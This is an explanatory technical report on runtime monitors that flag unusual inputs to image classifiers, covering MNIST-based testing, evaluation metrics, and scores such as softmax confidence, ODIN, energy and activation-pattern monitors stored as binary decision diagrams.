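# Runtime monitors for image classifiers: how they flag unusual inputs and how they are tested on MNIST

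## What a runtime monitor does and how MNIST is used to test one

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. Neural networks do this well. A small network trained on scans of handwritten digits labels almost 99% of new digits correctly. But the list has no entry for "none of these", so the network gives one of its labels to any image it receives. A runtime monitor runs alongside the classifier while the system is in use. For each input, it either accepts the classifier's label or rejects it and raises an alarm.

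Runtime monitors are needed because developers usually build and test a classifier on data from one source, then assume that inputs in service will come from that source too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the closed-world assumption and gives ordinary examples of it failing, such as a vision model trained on daytime images running at night, or a car built for the European market passing a Chinese traffic sign. An input from the same source as the training data is in-distribution, which in practice means an image from the matching test set. An input unlike the training data is out-of-distribution, or OOD.

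Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in their tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that a perception system cannot compare its output with the truth while it runs, so a monitor has to use indirect evidence. That evidence may come from a second sensor, physical laws that the output should obey, consistency between successive frames, or the network's own computation. Single images of digits offer no second sensor or sequence of frames, so the monitors tested on them examine the image itself or the numbers that the network computes from it.

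### Why a digit classifier names a digit when the image is a shirt

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list, and one neuron produces each entry. In its simplest form, a neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds the products and applies a function to the sum. The function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

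The layers between the image and the output are called hidden layers, and most monitors watch the last one. The output layer of a digit classifier has ten neurons, one per digit, and their raw scores are called logits. The classifier's answer is the digit with the largest logit, so even a photograph of a shirt gets a digit. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) note in *Outside the Box* that a classifier must "by definition" output one of the classes it was trained for.

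A final step, softmax, turns the logits into values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. For logits z₁ to z₁₀, the softmax value of digit i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_{10}}}$$

The largest of these values is the softmax confidence, and people often read it as the network's confidence in its answer. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, softmax gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Logits of −5, −8 and −9 give the same three values, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. So an image that matches every class badly can still get a confidence close to 1 if it matches one class a little less badly than the rest.

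For their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues trained networks on digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The softmax confidence was between 0.95 and 1 for about 4,000 of the pictures.

### What the monitor adds

Henzinger and colleagues describe running the network and the monitor in parallel on the same input. Together they output the network's class if the monitor accepts it, or a warning that amounts to "do not know" if it doesn't. The monitor does not correct the network's answer. The rest of the system handles the warning, and may pass the image to a person, fall back on another sensor or log the case for the developers.

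*Into the Unknown*, a 2020 paper that proposes its own monitor, groups earlier methods by what they examine. Some model the distribution of the inputs, some compare neuron values with a record of normal ones, and some use the softmax output. Modelling the inputs needs no access to the classifier, but according to the paper it takes more computation at run time. A monitor that uses only the outputs is the easiest to build, but the clothing experiment shows its weakness.

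Some monitors check a network's hidden activations. To build one, the developer runs the training images through the trained network again, records the activations at one or more layers, and stores a compact summary of them for each digit. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor checks whether the image's activations fit the summary for the predicted digit. The monitor doesn't change the network, so a developer can add one to a classifier that someone else trained, provided the activations are accessible.

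Henzinger and colleagues state that the method assumes activations near the output are similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. This is plausible for the digits in the training set, since training pushes the network to separate them. It is less obviously true of a shirt, because ordinary training doesn't force the activations for a shirt to differ from those for an eight, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

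### MNIST and the unusual images set against it

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 greyscale pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, 0 to 9. Its makers assembled it before the summer of 1994 from scans held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some of the digits were written by Census Bureau staff and others by high-school students. The makers scaled every digit to the same size and centred it, so the images are far more uniform than photographs.

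Researchers who design monitors often use MNIST because it is small and a network learns it quickly. In experiments by Henzinger and colleagues, a network reached about 99% accuracy after ten passes through the training images. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software tool for building and comparing monitors, describes MNIST and CIFAR-10 as often sufficient for trying out a new method. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

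High accuracy also makes a monitor's false alarms easier to identify. If a classifier gets many ordinary images wrong, it is hard to tell whether a monitor that rejects some of them is working well or badly. On MNIST the classifier makes about one mistake in a hundred, so nearly every alarm on an ordinary digit is clearly false. This is not true of CIFAR-10, where the networks in *Outside the Box* had test accuracies from 71% to 95%, depending on how many classes they had to tell apart.

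A test also needs images that the monitor ought to reject. MNIST contains none, and researchers make them in three ways.

**Leaving out digits.** The experimenter trains the network on some of the digits and uses the others as unknown inputs. Henzinger and colleagues train on the first k digits, for every k from 2 to 9, build a monitor from the same training images, and then run both on the whole test set of ten digits. When k is 6, for example, the network learns 0 to 5, and 6 to 9 are unknown. They report that choosing the classes in a different order made no significant difference. About 80% of the test images are unknown when k is 2, and about 10% when k is 9. Held-out digits have the same pen strokes, size and background as the known ones, so a monitor cannot flag them just for being a different kind of picture. The network always misclassifies them because the correct digit is not one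 of its possible outputs.

Some tests take their unusual inputs from another dataset. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing in MNIST's 28 by 28 format, with the same split of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, so it fits a digit classifier without conversion. KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used notMNIST (characters in computer typefaces), Omniglot (handwritten characters), and CIFAR-10 photographs converted to greyscale and rescaled. Some of these datasets are further from MNIST than others. Azeem and colleagues classify KMNIST as an "unseen object" in a familiar setting and CIFAR-10 as a "new world" that has no concept in common with digits.

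Borrowed images need checking, too, because some may contain objects from the classes that the classifier was trained to recognize. Azeem and colleagues give the example of a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has a truck class, being shown a German traffic sign with a truck on it. If the network labels the image "truck", the label is correct, so they would leave the image out of the count. Photographs of house numbers pose the same problem for a digit classifier.

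**Distorting digits.** A program can take the MNIST test images and add noise, rotate them, raise the contrast, or invert them to show dark strokes on a white background. The *Monitizer* tool generates such sets automatically, along with blurred and brightened images. It also makes adversarial examples, which are digits with small changes calculated to mislead the network. Experimenters can make unlimited images this way and control how strong the distortion is. Azeem and colleagues note that the distortion has to be strong enough to turn a normal input into an unusual one, and there is no clear threshold for this. The network will probably still read a slightly noisy 3 correctly, and a 6 turned upside down looks like a normal 9. Researchers disagree about whether a monitor's job is to catch unusual inputs or wrong predictions, and therefore about whether it should reject an odd image that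 the classifier gets right.

### Counting detections and false alarms

A monitor either flags an image or accepts it, and the image is either unusual or normal, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose an experimenter runs a monitor on 100 normal digits and 100 unusual images. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Unusual image (should be rejected) | Normal image (should be accepted) |
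|---|---|---|
| Monitor rejects | 80 detections (true positives) | 10 false alarms (false positives) |
| Monitor accepts | 20 misses (false negatives) | 90 correct acceptances (true negatives) |

A monitor might reject 80 of 100 inputs that it should reject and 10 of 100 that it should accept. Its detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of the first group that it rejects, here 80%. Its false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of the second group that it rejects, here 10%. Its false discovery proportion is the share of all its rejections that are false alarms, here 10 of 90, or 11.1%.

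The false alarm rate and the false discovery proportion are close here only because the experiment has as many unusual images as normal ones. With 200 normal digits instead of 100, the false alarm rate would stay at 10%, but the false discovery proportion would rise to 20%. Papers on monitors do not always use different names for the two, so it is safer to rely on a paper's definition than on the name it uses.

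Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a monitor. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that when one kind of input is much more common than the other, a detector can score well by always giving the same verdict. If one image in a hundred is unusual, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

Most monitors compute a score for how suspicious the input is and raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. Some scores measure familiarity instead, so the monitor raises an alarm when the score is below the threshold. Suppose the monitor in the example gives scores from 0 to 3, and the table above came from raising an alarm at 2 or more. The same scores would give different results at other thresholds.

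| Score | Normal images with this score | Unusual images with this score | Detection rate if alarms start here | False alarm rate | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50 | 50% | 2% | 3.8% (2 of 52) |
| 2 | 8 | 30 | 80% | 10% | 11.1% (10 of 90) |
| 1 | 30 | 15 | 95% | 40% | 29.6% (40 of 135) |
| 0 | 60 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% (100 of 200) |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 catches 15 more unusual images but causes 30 more false alarms. Raising it to 3 removes 8 false alarms but misses 30 more unusual images. No setting improves both figures, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

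In a real application, the developer has to set the threshold before knowing what the unusual inputs will look like. One solution, used by Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, is to take only normal (in-distribution) images and set the threshold at a quantile of their scores, so that a chosen share of them passes. In the example, a developer who wants 90% of normal digits to pass would start the alarms at 2. The detection rate then depends on which unusual inputs the monitor encounters.

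Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. As Hendrycks and Gimpel also explain, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

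In the example, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to pair an unusual image with a normal one. The unusual image has the higher score in 8,500 pairs, and the two scores are equal in 1,090. Counting each tie as half gives 9,045 out of 10,000, an AUROC of about 0.90.

The AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use, including the one here that rejects 40% of normal digits, so two monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly at the low false alarm rates that matter in practice. A monitor that stores fixed ranges of neuron values has no AUROC because it outputs only yes or no, so Azeem and colleagues had to leave it out of their AUROC comparison. Hashemi and colleagues compared their own monitor with one of this type by adjusting their threshold until the false alarm rates were similar and then comparing the detection rates.

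All these rates are estimates from a finite set of images. Azeem and colleagues use the standard 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of images used to measure it. For a false alarm rate of 10%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 6 percentage points with 100 digits and 0.6 points with the full MNIST test set of 10,000, so random sampling explains little of the larger differences between published results on these digits.

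### The network that three of the experiments share

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka tested their monitor on a small convolutional network for MNIST. Henzinger and colleagues reused its design for their own monitor, as did Hashemi and colleagues.

The network begins with two convolutional layers, the first with 40 filters and the second with 20. Each filter covers 5 by 5 pixels. It slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, producing a map of where its feature occurs. After each layer, a max-pooling step keeps only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block, which halves the height and width of the maps.

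Four fully connected layers follow, with 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons. Each neuron in these layers receives all the numbers from the layer before. The output layer has one neuron per class. ReLU follows every layer except the output, so the last hidden layer represents a 784-pixel image as 40 non-negative numbers. The version that Cheng and colleagues trained on all ten digits correctly classified 99.34% of the training images and 98.81% of the validation images.

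The three groups used the same network design but not the same trained weights. Henzinger and colleagues and Hashemi and colleagues left out some digit classes, so they trained a new network for each number of known classes, with one output neuron per class. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs on ordinary digits and measured how often an alarm coincided with a wrong answer. The shared design removes one large source of difference between the results, but the figures still measure different things.

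## Rejecting inputs on which the classifier's confidence is low

The simplest monitor needs only the classifier's output and raises an alarm when the softmax confidence for an image is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this rule in 2016 and offered it as a baseline for later methods. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) described it as a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to surpass. Henzinger and colleagues compared their own monitor with it in the test with held-out digits.

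### The baseline on MNIST

For MNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a fully connected network with three layers of 256 neurons, which misclassified 1.69% of the test digits. They compared its confidence on these digits with its confidence on five sets of unusual images. Two of the sets were random noise, one with pixel values drawn from a bell curve (Gaussian) and the other with values drawn evenly from a fixed range (uniform).

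| Unusual images | AUROC | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.99 | 83% |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.96 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in greyscale | 0.95 | 87% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| notMNIST (typeface characters) | 0.85 | 92% |
| All five sets | 0.91 | 89% |

The network classified pure noise as a digit with about 90% confidence, so its confidence can't be read as the probability that it is right. Confidence can still be used to rank inputs, because the network was usually more confident on real digits than on noise.

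The threshold therefore has to be close to 1. A threshold of 0.5 would reject at most 16% of the notMNIST images, because the classifier's mean confidence on them could not be as high as 92% if more of them had a confidence below 0.5.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested whether low confidence identifies the digits that the network misclassifies. The AUROC was 0.97, even though the network's mean confidence on its wrong answers was 86%. They reported precision as well, which is the share of alarms that are correct (1 minus the false discovery proportion). Averaged over all detection rates, precision was about 48%, compared with 1.7% for random alarms, so about half of the monitor's alarms would be false. Errors are so rare on MNIST that even a small false alarm rate produces as many false alarms as real ones.

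### Why confidence stays high on strange images

In the clothing experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a monitor that rejected inputs with confidence below 0.95 would have missed about 40% of the pictures. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute such high confidence to the exponential function in softmax, which turns a modest difference between logits into a confidence close to 1. With two classes, a difference of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993.

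In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove the stronger result that scaling up an image can bring a ReLU network's softmax confidence arbitrarily close to 1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If all the pixels of an image are multiplied by a growing factor α, the scaled image therefore eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, each logit changes linearly with α. Unless two classes have exactly the same weights in that region, the logit with the largest slope pulls away from the others, and the softmax confidence approaches 1.

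Suppose there are two classes, with logits 2α + 1 and α + 3 in the final region. At α = 2 the logits are equal and the confidence is 0.5. At α = 7 the first logit is larger by 5 and the confidence is 0.993, and at α = 12 the confidence is 0.99995. The confidence therefore rises as the input moves further from anything in the training set.

The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but an image's pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and test how much of the effect remains in images. They scaled images of uniform noise by the smallest factor α that raised a network's confidence to 99.9%. The median α over 10,000 trials was only 1.5 for their MNIST network, compared with 28.1 for a network trained on photographs of house numbers. They then clipped the scaled pixels to the valid range, which for α = 1.5 turns every pixel above two thirds of full brightness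 white. Of the resulting MNIST-sized images, 98.7% still got a confidence above 95%.

They also tested the softmax baseline on ordinary sets of unusual images, using a convolutional network with a test error of 0.51%. As in many papers on these scores, they set the threshold so that 95% of normal images pass and report the share of unusual images that also pass. They call this share the false positive rate because they count normal images as positives. A value of 12.1% means the monitor detects 87.9% of the unusual images at a false alarm rate of 5%. The table gives the results in that form.

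| Unusual images | Mean confidence | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | The same after special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 46% | 0.998 | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 49% | 0.996 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 65% | 0.972 | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 82% | 0.883 | 62.6% | 68.7% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 0.031 | 0% | 95.8% |

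The baseline did much better on clothing here than one would expect from the tutorial's histogram. One likely reason is that Hein and colleagues trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that they say reduces overconfidence by itself. Letters were harder to detect than clothing, as expected, since they are pen strokes on a black background, like the digits. For the last row, an optimizer changed each noise pixel by up to 0.3 to raise the network's confidence. The resulting images still looked nothing like digits, but the network was more confident about them than about nearly every real digit, so the AUROC was far below 0.5.

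The last column shows their own remedy, a special training method. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, altered in the same adversarial way, and the training loss penalizes any confidence on them. The test error rose only to 0.66%, and the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence on noise was 3 × 10¹⁵ after this training. But the gain on letters was small, and a developer who receives a finished classifier must retrain it to use the method. The other repairs change the score but not the network.

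### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before applying softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_{10}/T}}$$

With T = 1 this is ordinary softmax, and a larger T pulls the values closer together. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the classifier's answer stays the same. Researchers already used the method for calibration, which means adjusting a network's confidence to match how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it to be the simplest and fastest calibration method, and often the most effective.

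Cheng and colleagues applied it to the digit classifier that had classified clothing images with high confidence. They report that, with T = 3 and a cut-off of 0.6, the monitor filters out a large part of the clothing images while maintaining performance on digits.

A larger T helps because it changes the ranking of images. Compared with ordinary softmax, the scaled score is stricter with images whose losing logits are all equal. If the nine losing digits have the same logit, the winning digit reaches 0.6 at T = 3 only when its ordinary confidence is at least 0.996, but an ordinary confidence of 0.77 is enough if one losing digit is a close rival and the other eight are far behind. If the ranking stayed the same, a cut-off of 0.6 at T = 3 would be equivalent to some fixed cut-off on ordinary confidence.

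Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, give a reason why raising the softmax temperature T should help. When their network, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, was given a photograph of a dog, the logit for "cat" was close behind "dog", while those for "car" and "truck" were far lower. For an image from another dataset, one logit was large and the rest were close together. Familiar images tend to resemble some of the wrong classes more than others, and this is less true of unusual images. They show that as T grows, the ranking of images by confidence depends increasingly on the average lead of the top logit over the others. This is why raising T beyond about 100 made little further difference in their tests.

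The MNIST tests used a temperature T of 1000. For Omniglot, greyscale CIFAR-10 and two kinds of noise, the AUROC was at least 0.996 with plain softmax and rounded to 1.000 with temperature scaling. The gain was larger on notMNIST, where the AUROC rose from 0.972 to 0.982 and the detection rate at 5% false alarms rose from 89.7% to 91.3%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2016 results. Liang and colleagues state that they used the same MNIST classifier as Hendrycks and Gimpel, but their network had a test accuracy of 99.34%, while the earlier one had 98.31%. Plain softmax confidence on notMNIST gave an AUROC of 0.85 with the earlier network and 0.972 with theirs. This difference is about twelve times as large as the gain from temperature scaling. A comparison of monitors on MNIST therefore needs to run all of them on the same trained network.

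Hein and colleagues point out that temperature scaling does not solve the problem of high confidence on inputs far from the training data. In the example with logits 2α + 1 and α + 3, a temperature of 3 only delays the rise in confidence, which reaches 0.993 at α = 17 instead of α = 7.

### ODIN: changing the image slightly before scoring it

Liang and colleagues combine the temperature with a second step and call the whole method ODIN. The monitor runs the network once and calculates how the log of the top softmax value would change with each pixel. It then shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises that value:

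$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x; T)\big)$$

The monitor runs the network again on the altered image x̃ and compares the new top value with the threshold, but the label still comes from the original image. The alteration does the opposite of an adversarial attack, which changes pixels to lower the network's confidence in the right answer.

This step raises the classifier's confidence on every image, but it tends to do so more for normal images, which widens the difference between them and unusual ones. For small ε, the log of the top value rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixels. Liang and colleagues found that this sum was usually larger for normal images than for unusual ones, even when both started with the same score. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and the results get worse.

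For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped photographs from a 200-class dataset, ODIN raised the detection rate at 5% false alarms from 65.3% to 95.7%. ODIN helped much less when the unusual inputs were unknown classes from the same dataset. For a network trained on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and tested on the other 20, it raised the detection rate only from 15.9% to 18.9%. MNIST digits held out of training pose the same kind of problem, since they are also unknown classes from the same dataset.

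Liang and colleagues set ε to 0 for MNIST, so the published results don't measure the effect of the pixel step. The gain on notMNIST came from the temperature alone.

ODIN needs more computation than the baseline, since the monitor has to calculate slopes and run the network twice. In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images held out from each set of unusual images. A monitor in service can't be tuned this way, because nobody has a sample of the unusual inputs to come. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that this method gives a separate ε for every test set and proposes a way to choose ε from normal images only. When Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on images from a different set, the results were usually close, but in the worst cases they were noticeably worse. For one set, the share of missed images rose from 7.5% to 14.9%.

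### The energy score

Softmax confidence, with or without a temperature, depends only on the differences between logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, propose a score that also depends on how large the logits are:

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_{10}}\right)$$

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" computes a score from the classifier's outputs before softmax and calls it energy, after a quantity in physics with the same form. Low energy indicates a familiar image, so the monitor raises an alarm when the energy is above a threshold, which the developer sets using normal images. The formula includes a temperature T, but the paper recommends T = 1 because higher temperatures made the score worse in its tests. The monitor does not require retraining the network or running it a second time.

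Here is how the scores compare for three invented images and a classifier with three classes.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Confidence at T = 3 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 0.811 | −8.00 |
| 4, −2, −3 | 0.997 | 0.811 | −4.00 |
| 8, 8, 1 | 0.500 | 0.477 | −8.69 |

The second image has the same logits as the first, each reduced by 4. The gaps between the logits are unchanged, so softmax gives both images the same confidence at any temperature. Their energies differ by 4, and a threshold of −6 would accept the first image and reject the second. Liu and colleagues report a similar pair from a CIFAR-10 network. A normal image and a photograph of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

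The log of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit, which is −8.003 + 8 = −0.003 for the first image and −4.003 + 4 = −0.003 for the second. Adding the largest logit cancels the overall level of the logits, so the softmax confidence does not reflect it. Energy is useful when an unusual image lowers all the logits together but leaves one class clearly ahead, as would happen with a shirt that weakly resembles an 8 and resembles the other digits even less.

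The third image shows the opposite case. Its two highest logits are equal, so the classifier's choice between those classes is arbitrary. Softmax confidence is 0.5, and the baseline raises an alarm. But the image has the lowest energy of the three, so the energy score ranks it as the most familiar. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 could produce logits like these. Softmax confidence may well be better than energy at catching wrong answers on ordinary digits.

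Liu and colleagues argue that training gives the training images larger logits overall, and so lower energy, because it raises the logit of the correct class. But training also lowers the other logits, and the training loss depends only on the softmax values, so it doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, which energy measures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes a method that limits shifts in that level during training. With ordinary training, a developer has to check for each network whether the level separates normal from unusual images.

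Liu and colleagues compared softmax confidence, ODIN and energy scores on a CIFAR-10 network with six sets of unusual images, but did not test on MNIST. At a 5% false alarm rate, the average detection rate was 49% with softmax confidence, 64% with ODIN and 67% with energy. The average AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.909 with softmax to 0.919 with energy, and softmax had the higher AUROC on two of the six sets (textures and house numbers). Most of the improvement was therefore at low false alarm rates.

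The argument about distant inputs also applies to energy. In the example with logits 2α + 1 and α + 3, the energy falls roughly in step with −(2α + 1) as α grows, so an image appears more familiar the further it is from the training data.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work simplified these scores and showed how much they depend on the network. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), follow-up studies concluded that ODIN works mainly because a high temperature undoes the effect of softmax and brings the score back to the logits. This led to MaxLogit, which uses the largest logit as the score, without softmax. MaxLogit is close to the energy score: with ten classes, the largest logit and the negative of the energy differ by at most log 10, about 2.3, and they are almost equal when one logit is much larger than the rest.

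*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports tests on networks trained on few MNIST digits, in some cases 500, with Fashion-MNIST, Omniglot, KMNIST and notMNIST as the unusual inputs. A Bayesian network keeps a range of plausible values for each weight and combines the resulting outputs. On average, scores based on the largest logit or on the spread of the softmax values detected unusual inputs better with Bayesian networks than with ordinary ones. notMNIST was an exception, mainly at the smaller training sizes.

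Most recent comparisons use photographs larger than MNIST's images. In one table in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), the average AUROC over five sets of unusual images is 0.861 for softmax confidence, 0.880 for energy, 0.882 for MaxLogit and 0.902 for GEN, a newer score. In the paper's other tables, energy's average ranges from 0.574 to 0.829. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) also found, in a test on plant diseases, that energy did better than softmax confidence without retraining.

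No score is best on every network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared the three scores on three image classifiers, measuring how many unusual images each score missed when 95% of normal ones were accepted. Softmax confidence was best on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3 and MaxLogit on Swin Transformer. The paper attributes this to how each score treats the classes the network did not predict. High logits for these classes lower the softmax confidence, but they make an energy monitor more likely to accept the image, as in the third row of the example. Which treatment works better depends on how a given network responds to unusual images.

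*TriScore* (2026) identifies another source of error. Training can leave some classes with consistently higher logits than others, which makes the energy depend partly on which class the network chose. To correct for this, the paper subtracts each class's average logit on normal images from that class's logit before computing the energy.

All these scores work only if unusual images change the logits consistently, which subtly unusual images may not do. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) includes a test on photographs that differed only slightly from the ImageNet training images. Energy and ODIN both had an AUROC of about 0.58 to 0.59, little better than chance, and so did two methods that use the network's internal features.

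## Storing which neurons switch on for each digit

Softmax confidence and energy depend only on the ten logits. The monitor that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2018 uses the last hidden layer, which has 40 neurons in their MNIST network. It records which neurons are on, but not how large their activations are. When the network assigns a new image to a digit, the monitor checks whether any training image of that digit produced the same pattern of on and off neurons. If none did, it raises an alarm.

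Cheng and colleagues assume that neurons near the output respond to high-level features of the image, such as a closed loop or a long vertical stroke in a digit. They read a positive activation as "feature present" and a zero as "feature absent". If the network calls an image an 8, but no 8 in the training set had the same combination of features, there is some reason to doubt the answer.

### Recording the patterns

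The monitor turns the activation v of each neuron into one bit:

$$b(v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The 40 bits are the image's activation pattern. After training, the developer runs the training images through the network again, and the program adds only the patterns of correctly classified images to the set for their digit. The network misclassifies few MNIST training images, so each digit's set comes from roughly 6,000 images. The set may hold fewer patterns than that because several images can share one.

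If the network classifies a new image as a 3, the monitor looks for its pattern only in the set for 3, even if hundreds of 8s produced the same pattern.

### Binary decision diagrams

The monitor should also accept patterns that differ only slightly from a stored one. Including these could expand a list of 6,000 patterns, which a computer could easily search, to millions. Cheng and colleagues therefore store each set as a binary decision diagram, or BDD.

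A BDD is a flowchart for deciding whether a pattern belongs to a set. Each node stands for one neuron and has two arrows leaving it, one to follow if the neuron is off and one if it is on. Every path ends at "stored" or "not stored".

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the set contains the patterns 001 and 011. A flowchart that checks every neuron on every path needs seven nodes: one for neuron 1, two for neuron 2 and four for neuron 3. It can be shrunk by merging nodes that lead to identical results and removing any node whose two arrows lead to the same place. Every path on which neuron 1 is on ends at "not stored", so that half of the chart disappears. On the other half, the result depends only on neuron 3, so neuron 2 drops out as well. The two remaining nodes check that neuron 1 is off and neuron 3 is on. This is often written 0-1, where the dash means that the bit can have either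 value.

*Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) describes binary decision diagrams in which every path checks the variables in the same order. Each set then has exactly one reduced diagram, so it is easy to test whether two sets are equal. Bryant reports that the diagrams stay manageable in most applications.

Checking an image means following one path, which takes at most 40 steps for 40 neurons. Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that checking time grows in proportion to the number of monitored neurons. This time doesn't depend on how many patterns the set contains.

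The size of the diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it checks the neurons. For example, suppose 40 neurons form 20 pairs, and the two neurons in a pair are always both on or both off. If the diagram checks each pair together, it needs 60 nodes. If it checks the first neuron of every pair and then all the second ones, it needs about 3.1 million, because it has to keep track of 20 earlier values at once. Finding the best order is a hard computational problem (NP-complete), so programs rely on rules of thumb.

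### Accepting patterns that are nearly the same

The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. Cheng and colleagues let the developer choose a distance γ, and the monitor accepts any pattern within γ of a stored one. They call the enlarged set the network's "comfort zone" for that class.

The BDD makes this enlargement simple through an operation called existential quantification. Applied to one neuron, it keeps every pattern that would be in the set for at least one value of that neuron, which amounts to letting the neuron be on or off. If f(b₁, …, b₄₀) is true for the patterns in the set, the operation for neuron j gives

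$$\exists b_j\, f = f(\dots, b_j = 0, \dots) \ \text{or} \ f(\dots, b_j = 1, \dots)$$

Cheng and colleagues illustrate it with a set that contains only 001.

| Neuron that may take either value | Result | Patterns included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -01 | 001, 101 |
| 2 | 0-1 | 001, 011 |
| 3 | 00- | 001, 000 |

The union of the three results is 001, 101, 011 and 000, which are exactly the patterns within distance 1 of 001. Repeating the procedure on this set gives the patterns within distance 2.

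With 40 neurons, a single pattern has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 at distance 2, so 821 patterns lie within distance 2, counting the pattern itself. The diagram for all of them needs only 114 nodes, because at each neuron it just has to track whether the path so far contains zero, one or two mismatches.

Even at distance 2, the monitor accepts very few of the roughly 1.1 trillion patterns that 40 bits allow. If a digit's 6,000 training images all gave different patterns and none of their neighbourhoods overlapped, the enlarged set would contain about 4.9 million patterns, or fewer than five in every million possible.

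If γ is too small, the monitor rejects ordinary digits over trivial differences, while at γ = 40 it would accept everything. Cheng and colleagues recommend increasing γ step by step on labelled validation images until images that raise an alarm are likely to be misclassified.

### Results on ordinary digits

The network misclassified 1.19% of the MNIST validation images. The second and third columns of the table show Cheng and colleagues' published results, and the last two show the false alarm rate and the detection rate for errors calculated from them.

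| Distance γ | Images that trigger an alarm | Share of these that the network misclassified | False alarm rate (calculated) | Errors detected (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 6.9% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 1.6% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 0.4% | 16% |

The conversion was calculated for this report and assumes that the validation set was the usual 10,000 MNIST test images, of which the network got 119 wrong and 9,881 right. At distance 0, the monitor would raise 766 alarms, 82 of them on wrong answers. The other 684 would be false alarms, which is 6.9% of the 9,881 right answers. At distance 1, the monitor would catch 44 errors in 201 alarms, and at distance 2 it would catch 19 in 60. The published percentages match these whole numbers almost exactly, so the assumption is probably right.

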